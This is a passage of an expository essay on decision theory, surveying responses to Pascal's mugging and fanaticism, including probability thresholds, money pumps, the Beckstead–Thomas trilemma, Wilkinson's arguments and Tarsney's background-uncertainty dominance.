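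Hanson's reasoning also depends on the kind of payoff, because any of N people could have been the one who chooses, but a paperclip couldn't. *Pascal's Mugging and One-shot Problems* points out that the argument therefore doesn't protect an agent that only wants paperclips. One could extend the argument to a very long life by asking how likely it is that today is the day on which all the others depend. Yudkowsky suggests a version that counts causes instead of people, on which any given point in a network of causes is unlikely to have a unique influence over a vast number of others. That may cover paperclips, but not a single outcome of enormous value, such as one moment of happiness worth a googolplex ordinary ones.

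*What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* defends penalties on large payoffs as the most promising way to justify refusing the mugger. It grants that an agent applying them would still take some long shots.

### The rule of ignoring small probabilities

Another option is to leave the probabilities as they are and ignore the smallest ones, as Nicolaus Bernoulli wanted to do with the St. Petersburg game. In the 18th century the mathematician Jean le Rond d'Alembert treated a very long run of heads as possible in theory but not in practice. The naturalist Georges-Louis Leclerc, Comte de Buffon, proposed ignoring probabilities below one in 10,000, which was roughly a healthy 56-year-old man's chance of dying within the next day. Buffon thought such a man didn't worry about that risk.

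With a threshold t, the simplest version of the rule works as follows:

- List the possible outcomes of each option, with their probabilities.
- Remove every outcome whose probability is below t.
- Scale up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.
- Choose the option that now has the highest expected utility.

With Buffon's threshold, only the first 13 tosses of the St. Petersburg game count, so it is worth about 6.5 ducats. The one-in-a-million long shot counts as a certain failure, so the safe plan is better however large N is.

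Philosophers have recently revived the idea of ignoring tiny probabilities, which some call Nicolausian discounting. According to Kaczmarek's *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, Nicholas Smith holds in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?* (2014) that rational agents may ignore them but don't have to. Bradley Monton goes further, arguing in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) that we should ignore them, because people who don't can needlessly end up poor or close to death.

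If Smith is right, the agent that stakes everything on the long shot was permitted to choose the safe plan, but it was not irrational to reject it. Its choice would be a mistake only under a requirement like Monton's.

Any exact threshold also makes a slight change in the odds matter a great deal, which seems hard to justify. Suppose a prize is worth a trillion units and the agent ignores chances below one in a million. A chance just above that threshold is worth about a million units, while a chance just below it is worth nothing.

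### Single attempts and whole plans

A long horizon makes the rule harder to apply. Suppose an agent ignores probabilities below one in a million and can make ten million independent attempts at a project. Each attempt costs 1 unit and has a one-in-ten-million chance of yielding a billion units. An attempt has an expected payoff of 100 units, but the agent ignores the chance of success and counts only the cost. If it judges every attempt this way, it forgoes a 63 percent chance of at least one success.

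| Attempts | Chance of at least one success | Threshold applied to each attempt | Threshold applied to the whole plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 million | ignore | ignore |
| 10 | just under 1 in a million | ignore | ignore |
| 1,000 | about 1 in 10,000 | ignore | count |
| 10 million | 63% | ignore | count |
| 20 million | 86% | ignore | count |

The same happens with dangers. An agent that ignores a one-in-ten-million risk of death ten million times will probably die of it. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* describes someone who ignores chances of one in 20 or less. He agrees to roll a 20-sided die, winning a penny on any number from 1 to 19 and losing a fortune on a 20. Over 20 rolls he has a 64 percent chance of losing the fortune at least once.

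Safety work depends on avoiding this mistake. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* points out that a pilot who skips a briefing will probably get away with it. Flying is safe because pilots diligently prepare for emergencies that most of them will never see.

So it seems better to apply the threshold to whole plans. *Pascal's Mugging and One-shot Problems* suggests treating any finite sequence of decisions as a single choice, which puts the chance that a plan of ten million attempts succeeds well above the threshold. But an agent that can't bind itself may be unable to carry out such a plan. When it has only ten attempts left, their combined chance is just under one in a million, so it will stop. When it has 11 left, it can predict that it will stop after the next one, so it considers that attempt alone and ignores it too. The same reasoning applies to 12 attempts, then 13, and so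 on back to ten million, so the agent never starts. It could count its past attempts as part of the plan, but those have already failed and don't make the next one more likely to succeed.

It is also unclear how much a plan should include. If an agent with an unlimited time horizon has the resources to repeat a long shot often enough, it can plan to do so and raise the probability of at least one success above the threshold in almost every case. Whether it takes a chance today then depends on how many similar chances it expects over the next million years.

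The same difficulty arises when the attempts are spread across many agents. If a billion agents each have one attempt, and each ignores it because its chance of success is tiny, the group gives up a near-certain success. If each agent instead treats the whole group's attempts as one plan, whether it should act depends on what strangers are doing, even if they can't affect its own chance of success.

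A long series of attempts doesn't always make success likely, though. In a story by Kosonen, Satan offers to toss a coin for humanity every fifty years. Heads would create a thousand googolplex happy planets, and tails would mean fifty years of agony for everyone on Earth. He can make 20 million offers before the Sun ends life on Earth, but the coin is so biased that the chance of ever getting heads is one in a googolplex. An agent that maximizes expected utility, with no upper limit on utility, accepts every offer. An agent that ignores probabilities below a threshold refuses, whether it considers single tosses or the whole series, and most people would agree with it.

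### Splitting outcomes and paying to remove an option

In *Probabilities Cannot Be Rationally Neglected* (2016), Yoaav Isaacs objects that ignoring small probabilities allows an agent to take arbitrarily high risks for arbitrarily small rewards. Suppose a lottery has ten million tickets. Of these, 100,000 pay 1 unit, and each of the other 9.9 million kills the agent at a slightly different moment. Each death has a probability of one in ten million, so an agent that ignores outcomes with probabilities below one in a million ignores all the deaths and treats the lottery as a certain gain of 1 unit.

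It seems natural to reply that the agent should count all the deaths as one outcome with a probability of 99 percent, though this requires it to know which differences between outcomes it may overlook. The philosopher Pietro Cibinel raises a related problem about gambles in which every outcome is unlikely but none seems negligible. If each of ten million raffle tickets wins a different prize, the simple rule removes every outcome and leaves nothing to evaluate. D'Alembert's run of a hundred heads is similar, since every other exact sequence of a hundred tosses is just as improbable, and some sequence has to occur.

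One of several versions that Kosonen compares avoids both problems. The agent orders the outcomes from worst to best and ignores only those at each end, up to the threshold. In the deadly lottery, this removes about ten of the worst deaths and leaves the risk of dying almost unchanged. In the raffle, it removes about ten of the best prizes and ten of the worst. This seems to answer the objection about splitting well, but it doesn't help with repeated attempts.

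Kosonen considers a money pump a particularly difficult challenge for anyone who ignores small probabilities. An agent who ignores probabilities below a threshold violates the von Neumann–Morgenstern independence axiom, because mixing in a third prospect can push a probability below the threshold. The money pump exploits this violation.

Suppose an agent ignores probabilities below one in a million. It holds a ticket that pays 1 unit if it rains tomorrow, which has a 10 percent chance. If it rains, someone will offer to swap that unit for a two-in-a-million chance of a billion units. The agent knows it would accept, because the gamble would then be worth 2,000 units to it. But today the chance of both rain and a win is only two in ten million, so the agent ignores it. It values the ticket at 0.1 units without the swap and at nothing with it, so it would pay 0.05 units now to have the offer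 withdrawn. It would then have its original ticket minus the fee, when it could have kept the ticket for free by declining the swap.

An agent that can bind itself avoids the fee by deciding today to decline. But if it rains, it must turn down a gamble that it would value at 2,000 times what it holds. A defender of the threshold might call this an acceptable consequence of sticking to a plan. However, this money pump needs only two offers and an ordinary forecast, while those against agents with unbounded utility need infinitely many bets or prizes. If vulnerability to a money pump shows that an agent is irrational, the case against the agent that ignores small probabilities is stronger than the case against the one that takes long shots.

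### Muggers and research projects

All these proposals treat the mugger's offer as one more long shot. Kaczmarek argues that an agent can accept long shots without paying muggers. He compares two requests for his pocket change:

- A shifty man promises to use a magic spell to save a quadrillion people in another dimension.
- A warlord promises to release medicine that would save millions of children if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days' time.

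Kaczmarek stipulates that the two offers have the same expected value. He would walk away from the man but play the warlord's game, and he thinks many people would do the same. A probability threshold can't explain the difference if both chances fall below it.

He explains that a successful spell would change his understanding of how the world works, while snow in Los Angeles would only surprise him. He first considers letting agents ignore any possibility that is far enough from their best model of the world. This fails when an agent is unsure which model is right. For example, one theory of physics might imply that a device in someone's garage would destroy the world, while a rival theory implies that it would do nothing. An agent that finds the two theories equally likely shouldn't switch the device on, however absurd the danger looks under the second theory.

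Kaczmarek therefore calls a possibility outlandish only if the agent has very little total confidence in the models where it occurs. An agent may ignore outlandish possibilities, but it must count unlikely events that fit a model it takes seriously. Because he considers the improbable models together, the agent can't dismiss a serious danger by dividing it among many of them.

The same distinction separates a mugger from many research projects. Suppose exactly one of ten million compounds cures a disease. Testing a compound costs 1 unit and the cure is worth a billion. A mugger also asks for 1 unit and promises a billion, and the agent gives him one chance in ten million of delivering. Both offers are worth 100 units in expectation, but the agent's evidence is quite different:

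- It can derive the odds for the compound from what it knows about the search. The odds for the mugger are a guess about how badly it might misunderstand the world.
- Each failed test improves the odds for the remaining compounds, and testing all of them is certain to find the cure. Ten million muggers may all fail for the same reason, namely that nobody has magical powers.
- The value of the cure doesn't depend on how sceptical the agent is. The mugger can hear the agent's odds and raise his promise to match.

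These differences are good reasons to check the mugger's odds more carefully. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, Russell (2022) has a friend advise Pascal to allow for mistakes about his own expected utilities, and we should expect mistakes in a guess about magic. But if the agent has taken all this into account and still arrives at a probability of one in ten million, standard expected utility theory values both offers equally. Treating them differently requires an extra principle, such as Kaczmarek's.

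Kaczmarek has doubts about the principle. He states it as a permission, so an agent may ignore one outlandish possibility and count another. If it were offered two equally unlikely magical bets, one with twice the reward of the other, it could ignore the better bet and take the worse one. Requiring agents to ignore outlandish possibilities would solve this, but he is reluctant to go that far because magic might be real. A requirement would also be bad for science, because some of the most valuable research tests ideas that almost nobody believes, and an agent that had to ignore those ideas would never pay for the experiments.

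The principle doesn't stop every mugger, either. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour (2021) describes one who wants Pascal to buy him a pint. He relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and the minuscule chance that an everyday action will affect it, and claims no magical powers. His argument needn't be outlandish in Kaczmarek's sense, so an agent that gives unlimited weight to small probabilities may still have to buy the drink. Such an agent would also have to risk everything on 332 heads in a row, a chance of about one in a googol, if it were sure that the coin was fair and the prize was real and large enough.

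## From 2013: fanaticism, timidity or intransitive preferences

Ignoring small probabilities has consequences that are hard to accept, and so does giving them unlimited weight. In his 2013 doctoral dissertation, the philosopher Nick Beckstead argued that no theory can avoid such consequences. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) develop the argument into a proof that every way of ranking prospects has at least one of three implausible properties.

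### What goes wrong in the devil's trades

The proof generalizes the devil's offers to the dying person, each of which multiplies the happy years by 10 and lowers the chance of getting them by 0.1 percent. Each trade looks good, but after 50,000 trades the last ticket looks much worse than the first. There are three things one can say about this:

- Fanaticism: the last ticket really is better. For any sure payoff and any positive probability, some finite payoff at that probability is better. (Beckstead and Thomas call this recklessness.)
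- Timidity: at least one of the trades was bad. A slight loss of probability sometimes can't be made up by any increase in payoff, however large.
- Intransitivity: every trade was an improvement, but the last ticket still isn't better than the first.

These are the only three options. If timidity is false, a large enough payoff can always make up for a slight loss of probability. So for any sure payoff, there is a series of prospects, each better than the one before, in which the probability falls by 0.1 percent at a time until it is as small as we like. If "better than" is also transitive, the last prospect is better than the sure payoff, which is what fanaticism means.

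If 0.1 percent seems too large to count as slight, a smaller cut makes the series longer, but it still ends. If the cuts keep shrinking so that the probability approaches one half without ever reaching it, the probability eventually differs from one half only slightly. One more slight cut then reaches one half, and another goes below it.

For an agent that maximizes expected value, fanaticism is true exactly when value has no upper bound. However small the probability, some payoff is then large enough to make the gamble better than a sure payoff, as in Aumann's argument. If value is bounded, the agent prefers the sure payoff once the probability is small enough.

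An agent that is averse to risk can still prefer a long shot to a safe plan. In Buchak's theory, an agent can give a probability p less weight than p when it evaluates a gamble. If it uses p², a one-in-a-million chance counts as one in a trillion. The original long shot's payoff then has to last more than 100 trillion years to beat the safe plan, but if utility has no ceiling, the agent will still prefer the long shot when the payoff lasts long enough.

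### The costs of timidity

An agent with a ceiling on utility becomes extremely cautious when it is close to the ceiling. Suppose that ten billion happy years would take an agent almost all the way there. Beckstead and Thomas offer it two bets on a fair coin:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | 10¹⁰ happy years | 1 hour of misery |
| Bet B | 10⁸⁰ happy years | 1 hour and 1 second of misery |

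The extra years in bet B add almost nothing to the agent's utility, so the agent may choose bet A to avoid an even chance of one more second of misery. This strange result does not depend on tiny probabilities. Raising the ceiling only produces the same result with larger numbers.

An agent that ignores the most extreme outcomes, up to a probability threshold, handles the coin sensibly. But slight changes in the odds still cause it trouble, as they do for any agent that uses an exact threshold.

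Some people may accept timidity because they think even a slight cut in the chance of an enormous payoff is a serious loss. Beckstead and Thomas answer with a raffle that has a 10 percent chance of saving 1,000 lives. Suppose we change it so that it saves ten times as many lives in 99 percent of the winning cases and one fewer in the remaining 1 percent. This seems a clear improvement. If we make this change 1,000 times, with the same cases gaining and losing each time, the raffle has a 9.9 percent chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and otherwise saves nobody. Anyone who prefers the original raffle has to reject at least one of the changes, and so must hold that a one in 1,000 chance of saving one fewer life can outweigh a nearly one in ten chance of saving ten times as many.

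Timidity can also make a choice depend on events that the agent can't affect. In the next example, N is a trillion times n, and probability p is more than a trillion times probability q. In one case, another galaxy will contain n happy lives whatever the agent does.

| | Probability p | Probability q | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in the other galaxy | n | 0 | 0 |
| Lives that option 1 adds | 0 | n | 0 |
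| Lives that option 2 adds | N | 0 | 0 |
| Total with option 1 | n | n | 0 |
| Total with option 2 | n + N | 0 | 0 |

Option 2 adds a trillion times as many lives with more than a trillion times the probability. But in total, option 1 offers n lives with probability p + q, while option 2 offers far more lives with the slightly lower probability p. Under a timid theory, option 2 is no better for some numbers like these.

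A ceiling can even make an agent take improbable scenarios more seriously. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians report that life has always been good, but can't quite rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible past. The choice is between a policy that would help everyone alive if the histories are true and one that would help a few people only if the conspiracy is real. If the histories are true, the world is already so close to the ceiling that helping everyone adds almost nothing. An agent with a ceiling may therefore choose the second policy, even though it will almost certainly help nobody.

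An agent might also be unsure whether its utility should have a ceiling. Suppose it is 99 percent confident that happy years stop adding value after 10,000, and 1 percent confident that each year always counts as much as the last. If it averages the two views, as it would under any other uncertainty, its overall utility has no ceiling, because 1 percent of an unlimited amount is still unlimited. It prefers the original long shot once N passes about 10 billion, instead of 100 million. Beckstead and Thomas prove a general version of this result, but they note that it could be taken as a reason not to average over theories of value. An agent could instead act on whichever theory it finds most likely.

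### Dyson's Wager

Wilkinson argues that denying fanaticism has consequences that are too hard to accept. In his main example, which he calls Dyson's Wager, someone has $2,000 to give to charity. One charity is certain to use it to save a person from malaria. The other studies whether a form of matter called positronium could run computations in the far future. Wilkinson supposes that the donation to research has a tiny chance, perhaps as low as one in 10¹⁰⁰, of bringing about infinitely many blissful lives that would not otherwise exist. He concludes that giving to the research is still better, and that it would also be better if the number of lives were finite but large enough.

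He grants that this sounds absurd, but he doubts that our intuitions about small probabilities are reliable. In one study, many people thought an operation with a 1 percent risk of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. In another, mock jurors were equally likely to convict on fingerprint evidence whether its false-positive rate was one in 100 or one in a million. Such findings are a good reason to distrust a feeling that tiny chances count for nothing, but they don't show that we should give those chances unlimited weight.

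Wilkinson therefore doesn't base his case on intuition or expected value. His first argument is a version of the devil's trades, and he admits that someone could answer it by rejecting one of the trades. His next argument relies on his view that multiplying every payoff by the same number shouldn't change how two prospects compare.

An agent whose utility equals the number of units it gets, up to a ceiling of 10,000, breaks this rule. It values a one-in-10,000 chance of 10,000 units at 1 unit, so it prefers that chance to a certain half unit. If we multiply all the payoffs by 200, the choice is between a certain 100 units and the same chance of 2 million. Because of the ceiling, the agent still values the chance at only 1 unit, so it takes the certain 100. Wilkinson shows that an agent can deny fanaticism without breaking the rule only if it is absurdly sensitive to small changes in probability.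 It must sometimes prefer a tiny payoff to an astronomical one because the tiny one is very slightly more likely.

Wilkinson accepts that the rule doesn't apply to dollars or apples, since each extra one can matter less the more a person has. He applies it to moral value, and holds that every unit of moral value counts equally. The best reply is therefore that an agent pursuing its own ends may value years as people value apples, with each extra year mattering less. An agent that says every year matters equally can't use this reply to justify refusing the long shot.

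### Egyptology and Indology

Wilkinson's remaining arguments are about the distant past. Since the 1980s, philosophers have raised an "Egyptology objection" to the view that we should maximize average well-being. On that view, whether it is good to have a child can depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, because their well-being counts toward the average. It seems absurd that a couple should have to study Egyptology before deciding whether to have a child.

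Wilkinson uses this to argue for what he calls Background Independence, the principle that adding the same known amount of value to every outcome shouldn't change how two prospects compare. A ceiling can violate this. Suppose the agent with a ceiling of 10,000 counts all the value there has ever been, and can add either 100 units for certain or 1,000 units with probability one half.

| Value in ancient Egypt | Total utility with the sure 100 | Expected utility with the gamble |
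|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 500 |
| 9,900 | 10,000 | 9,950 |

The agent should gamble if nothing good happened in ancient Egypt, and play safe if a great deal did.

It could avoid this with a differently shaped utility function. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, gives the example of an agent for which x units have utility −(½)ˣ. For this agent, 0 units are worth −1, 1 unit is worth −0.5, 2 units are worth −0.25, and no amount is worth more than 0. Adding one unit to every outcome halves all the utilities, which doesn't change how the agent ranks its options, so what happened in ancient Egypt no longer affects its choices.

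But the same function has no lower limit, so the agent is fanatical about losses even though it isn't about gains. Losing 1 unit has a utility of −2, and losing 20 has a utility of about −1 million, so the agent would rather lose 1 unit for certain than face a one-in-a-million chance of losing 20.

An agent that cares only about its own life has an easier answer, since its payoffs don't include the happiness of ancient Egyptians. But its own past can raise the same problem. If its utility depends on the total number of good years it ever has, and that total has a ceiling, how much risk it should take today may depend on how long it has already lived.

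The Indology objection is aimed at people who accept Background Independence but deny fanaticism. It uses the principle of stochastic dominance. One prospect stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value and a higher chance of reaching some level, in which case it should surely be better.

Suppose an agent refuses the original long shot, however large its payoff. The agent also cares about the total value in the world, including what happened in the ancient Indus Valley, about which it knows very little. For any target total, the safe plan's 100 units make up the shortfall only if everything else falls short by 100 or less. A big enough prize from the long shot would make up any shortfall, but the long shot succeeds only one time in a million. So the long shot is more likely than the safe plan to reach the target if a shortfall of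 100 or less is under a millionth as likely as any shortfall at all.

If the agent is uncertain enough about the past, this holds for every target. Wilkinson's example is a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve in which extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. In this case its spread would have to be at least about 100 million units. When that uncertainty is added to both plans, the long shot dominates the safe plan, so the agent has to judge the long shot better.

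Suppose the agent could spend years studying the Indus Valley and find out exactly how much value there was. Whatever it found, a known amount would be added to each outcome, so by Background Independence the agent would again judge the long shot no better than the safe plan. The agent knows this before it starts studying. Wilkinson finds it deeply irrational to hold a view while knowing that any possible discovery would overturn it.

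An agent that maximizes expected utility, and whose utility is bounded above and below, never has to reverse its view in this way. If it would judge the long shot no better whatever it discovered, it judges the long shot no better now. Its choices still depend on what happened in the past, which is the original Egyptology problem. It is also unclear how often anyone has the kind of uncertainty this argument requires. Wilkinson admits that we may know enough about ancient Egypt to rule out such uncertainty, and a Cauchy distribution gives some probability to amounts of happiness far larger than any Bronze Age civilization could have contained.

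### Principles that work against their own conclusion

Both the galaxy example and the Indology objection appeal to general principles. Russell shows that in their general form these principles count against fanaticism.

The principle behind the galaxy example is separability, which says that adding the same distant events to two prospects doesn't change which is better, even if we are uncertain about those events. It is powerful enough to justify the original long shot without any appeal to expected value. Applied to that example, Russell's proof uses a million equally likely states of the world. The long shot succeeds only in state 1, and the value in a distant galaxy varies from state to state:

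| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | … | State 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant galaxy | 0 | 100 | 200 | … | 99,999,900 |
| Safe plan plus galaxy | 100 | 200 | 300 | … | 100,000,000 |
| Long shot plus galaxy | N | 100 | 200 | … | 99,999,900 |

The last two rows contain the same totals in a different order, except that one has N where the other has 100 million. If N is more than 100 million, the long shot plus the galaxy dominates. By separability, the long shot is also better without the galaxy. The break-even point is the same as under expected value.

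But separability can't be true of all prospects if stochastic dominance is correct and only the total matters. Let W be a St. Petersburg game with prizes of 2, 4, 8 and so on. Russell tosses one extra coin to define two more games, X and Y:

| | Extra coin lands heads | Extra coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| W pays | 2, 4, 8, … | 2, 4, 8, … |
| X pays | 1, 1, 1, … | 3, 7, 15, … |
| Y pays | 3, 7, 15, … | 1, 1, 1, … |
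| X and Y together pay | 4, 8, 16, … | 4, 8, 16, … |

Taken alone, X yields 1 with probability one half, 3 with probability one quarter, 7 with probability one eighth, and so on. W has the same odds, but each of its payoffs is 1 unit larger, so W is better than X, and better than Y for the same reason. Separability then implies that W here and an identical W in a distant galaxy are better than X here and Y there, even though the two pairs yield the same total however the coins land.

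Restricting separability to prospects with finitely many outcomes would save the argument that uses a million states. Russell leaves open whether the restricted principle is true. The obvious reason to believe it is that distant events we can't affect shouldn't matter, but that reason supports the unrestricted principle just as well.

The Indology objection has a more serious problem, because fanatical agents also disagree with their better-informed selves. Fanaticism guarantees that prospects like the St. Petersburg game exist, even for agents that don't maximize expected utility. Beckstead and Thomas construct one by starting with any payoff. Some second payoff is so good that an even chance of it is better than the first, some third payoff is so good that a one-in-four chance of it is better than the second, and so on. A game that offers all these chances together is better than every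 prize it can give.

This already violates the plausible principle that one prospect is better than another if it is better than every possible outcome of the other. The game is better than every one of its own possible outcomes, so the principle implies that the game is better than itself, which is impossible.

Russell then imagines two independent games of this kind, the second with slightly larger prizes. The second game is better. But once the agent learns which prize the second game gave, that prize is finite and so worth less than the unplayed first game. Whatever the agent learns, it will stop thinking the second game better, which is the pattern Wilkinson called deeply irrational. Wilkinson's premises therefore contradict each other, because the principle he uses to criticize opponents of fanaticism also rules out fanaticism.

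A weaker principle survives, which says that if two prospects are equally good supposing some event doesn't happen, their overall ranking should match their ranking supposing it does. Russell proves that this principle, together with Background Independence and some further assumptions, leads to fanaticism about gains or about losses. So the problem isn't peculiar to the earlier example of an agent whose choices didn't depend on ancient Egypt but who was fanatical about losses.

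An agent could also keep the general principles and give up fanaticism, for instance by putting separate ceilings on nearby value and distant value and adding the two values together. It would then satisfy separability and never have to predictably reverse its view. But once a distant galaxy was good enough, no further improvement there could make up for some losses nearby. Russell calls all the consistent options strange and doesn't choose between them. His results leave fanaticism possible, but they remove much of the support it seemed to get from simple and attractive principles.

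### Paying for a swap that never happens

In *Infinite Prospects*, Russell and Isaacs (2020) argue that an agent with preferences like these can be led into a sure loss. Their example is Lin, who values each dollar as much as the last and owns a ticket for a St. Petersburg game. Someone offers Lin $100 and a ticket to a separate game with the same odds in exchange for the original ticket. The trip to make the swap costs only $50, so Lin sets out.

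On arrival, she learns that the other game has been played and that its ticket is worth $16. Her own ticket is still worth more to her than any finite sum, so she keeps it and goes home. She would have kept it whatever the other ticket had won, so the trip was certain to leave her with the same ticket and $50 less than if she had stayed at home.

Foreseeing the offer doesn't solve the problem. In another version, the stranger is coming to tell Lin what her own ticket has won, and will then offer her the unplayed one for $100. She knows that any finite result would make her accept. She would rather keep her own ticket unplayed, so she pays $50 to avoid the meeting, even though she could have listened to the news and refused the swap for free.

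Falling for earlier money pumps against unbounded utility was easier to excuse. McGee's gambler faced infinitely many bets and could improve on any finite set by accepting one more. Lin makes only two choices, and no other option does better than staying at home in every case. Russell and Isaacs add that it is normal to learn the answer to a question with infinitely many possible answers.

They also point out that the usual case for expected utility theory relies on the same considerations. Its defenders criticize rival theories because people who follow them can predictably regret their choices, pay to avoid information, or ignore advice from a better-informed friend who shares their goals. Lin does all of these things. Anyone who excuses her has to explain why the same behaviour counts against other theories.

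However, Lin loses this way only if the prizes have no upper limit. If the game stopped after 40 tosses, her ticket would be worth $40 to her, and she would swap it for one that had won $64. Finite gambles alone can't cause a loss like Lin's.

Russell and Isaacs aren't sure what to conclude. They find nothing wrong with Methuselah's preferences, although these lead to the same trouble as Lin's. They quote McGee, who argued for a ceiling on utility but still found it hard to believe that rationality requires one, because an agent should then give up a thousand years of happiness for a Snickers bar today if the happiness would start late enough.

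### A chance of living forever

Fanaticism is a claim about finite payoffs, but it leads to a similar claim about infinite ones. A fanatical agent prefers a one-in-a-googol chance of some extremely long but finite life to 100 years for certain. Living forever would be better still, so the agent also prefers a one-in-a-googol chance of living forever to the certain 100 years. The same holds for any other certain finite payoff and any other positive probability.

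This matters a great deal to an agent that might live forever. If it gives each year the same weight and thinks there is any chance that its hazard rate is zero, it already has some chance of an infinite payoff. Beckstead and Thomas show that, under a further plausible assumption, it should always prefer a higher chance of that payoff, whatever finite payoffs it has to give up.

Ordinary expected utility can't express this preference, but Chen and Rubio's surreal numbers can. Suppose an endless life is worth the infinite number ω and the agent has two plans:

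- Plan A gives a one-in-a-million chance of living forever and 100 years otherwise. It is worth 0.000001ω + 99.9999.
- Plan B gives a two-in-a-million chance of living forever and nothing otherwise. It is worth 0.000002ω.

Plan B is better by about a millionth of ω, which is more than any finite number, so replacing the 100 years with a googol years wouldn't change the ranking. With surreal numbers, the agent can compare its chances of living forever, but it still has no reason to settle for a finite life. The 100 years matter only if both plans give exactly the same chance of living forever, and an agent can hardly ever be sure of that.

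Such an agent might behave quite normally for a long time, since Beckstead and Thomas suggest that surviving and flourishing may be the best way to get both finite and infinite payoffs. But its reasons would be peculiar. Its main reason not to smoke would be the chance of living until someone discovers how to make life endless, and the pain of lung cancer would be a minor consideration.

The two aims could eventually conflict. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a civilization that has reached the limits of technology and is almost certain that infinite payoffs are impossible. It can use its resources to build a finite utopia or to keep looking for an infinite payoff. If it is obsessed with infinite payoffs, it will keep looking, increasingly certain that it will fail, and never build the utopia. Each further year of research does raise its expected payoff, whereas the agent that protected itself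 forever and never made a paperclip gained nothing even by its own standards.

A ceiling on the value of finite lives isn't enough to prevent this. Russell and Isaacs describe Maggie, who ranks outings to the aquarium infinitely far above outings to the park. She takes any increase, however small, in her chance of going to the aquarium, and considers the park only to break ties. Her preferences avoid all of Lin's problems, because a single infinite step in value doesn't create an endless series of ever better prizes. An agent could likewise refuse every finite long shot and still stake everything on a one-in-a-googol chance of living forever. To rule that out, it needs a ceiling that also covers an endless life, or enough discounting to make that life's total value finite.

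Surreal values also can't be extended to the St. Petersburg game. A ticket to the game is better than any finite prize. But anything better than every finite prize is also better than the ticket, because the ticket is certain to pay a finite amount. As Russell and Isaacs point out, the ticket therefore can't have a value in the surreal numbers or any other system.

### Giving up transitivity

The remaining option is to accept each of the devil's trades and deny that the last ticket is better than the first. The philosopher Larry Temkin argues in *Rethinking the Good* that "better than" isn't transitive. Wilkinson replies that the most convincing cases against transitivity involve several conflicting kinds of value, whereas these trades involve only one.

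An agent with intransitive preferences can also be exploited by a money pump. Suppose it makes all 50,000 trades, each time for a ticket it prefers, but still prefers its original year of life to the last ticket. It will then give up something, such as a week of that year, to get the original ticket back. The devil can offer the same trades again, and the agent loses another week each round.

This money pump uses a finite number of trades, and every ticket has a finite payoff. So unlike the losses of McGee's gambler and Lin, the agent's loss can't be attributed to infinity. Expected-utility maximizers are immune to this pump, whether or not their utility has a ceiling.

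The agent could avoid paying the fee by refusing to rank the first ticket against the last. But it would then have traded a certain year of life for almost certain death, and unlike a fanatical agent, it could not say that the result was worth it. It could also look ahead and stop after ten trades, but then, like a timid agent, it would have to turn down an eleventh trade that it considers an improvement.

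Beckstead and Thomas don't favour giving up transitivity, but they say their paper could reasonably make someone more confident in that option, because it presents new problems for fanaticism and timidity and none for intransitivity.

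## From 2018: permissive theories and background uncertainty

Beckstead and Thomas showed that fanaticism and timidity, both general claims about how to weigh probability against payoff, have consequences that are hard to accept. A more permissive theory of rationality could rule out only choices that are worse by almost any standard and leave the rest to the agent.

### Ruling out only dominated options

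*Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2019) proposes a theory of this kind, on which an option is rational exactly when no other available option stochastically dominates it.

In his example, a Heads ticket pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads, and a Tails ticket pays $2 if it lands tails. The Heads ticket does better when the coin lands heads, but the Tails ticket dominates it, because both have an even chance of paying at least $1 and only the Tails ticket can pay $2. It is hard to see a reason to prefer the Heads ticket when the Tails ticket is at least as likely to pay any given amount or more.

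Almost all decision theorists agree that choosing a dominated option is a mistake. Tarsney suggests, more surprisingly, that no other choice between prospects is a mistake. In the original example, neither plan dominates the other, because the long shot is more likely to yield over 100 units and the safe plan is more likely to yield at least 1, so the agent may choose either. But the theory also seems to permit choosing a 51 percent chance of saving 10 lives over a 50 percent chance of saving 1,000, which most people would call a mistake.

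### How unrelated uncertainty affects a choice

Tarsney replies that an agent that cares about the total value in the world doesn't know what that total will be, whichever option it chooses. For instance, it can't be sure how many inhabited planets there are or how good life on them is. He calls this background uncertainty. The agent's choice doesn't affect these things, but uncertainty about them can make one option dominate another.

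Suppose a gamble has an even chance of saving two lives and an even chance of costing one. On average it saves half a life, but it doesn't dominate doing nothing, because doing nothing costs no lives. Now suppose the agent is also unsure about the value of everything else, measured in lives from some reference point. The most likely figure is 0, and each step away from 0 in either direction is 10 percent less likely than the last.

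| Total value of at least | Chance if the agent does nothing | Chance if it takes the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | 94.2% | 94.5% |
| −10 | 83.5% | 84.1% |
| 0 | 52.6% | 54.5% |
| 10 | 18.4% | 19.6% |
| 20 | 6.4% | 6.8% |

The gamble also gives a better chance of reaching every other total, so it dominates. For any target, the gamble helps if it succeeds and everything else falls short by 1 or 2, and it hurts if it fails and everything else exactly meets the target. Success and failure are equally likely, so the gamble improves the chance of reaching the target if everything else is more likely to fall short by 1 or 2 than to meet the target exactly.

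This depends on neighbouring totals having similar probabilities. If each step away from 0 halved the probability, the gamble would have a 62.5 percent chance of reaching a total of at least 0, compared with 66.7 percent for doing nothing, and neither option would dominate.

Tarsney proves that the option with the higher expected value will always come to dominate if the background uncertainty meets two conditions:

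- Its tails are heavy enough. Moving a fixed distance along the scale must never change the probability by more than some fixed factor, even at the extremes. A normal distribution fails this test because its probabilities fall faster and faster.
- It is spread widely enough, compared with the payoffs at stake.

An option with a lower expected value can never come to dominate in this way. So the theory can require an agent to maximize expected value, even though expected value is not part of the theory.

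### Why the effect fades for long shots

The required spread becomes enormous when the higher expected value comes from a tiny chance of a huge payoff. Suppose the agent must choose between 1 unit for certain and a chance of a larger prize. The table shows how likely the prize must be for the gamble to dominate the sure unit. In the narrow background, each step away from the most likely total is 10 percent less likely than the one before, and in the wide background it is 0.1 percent less likely.

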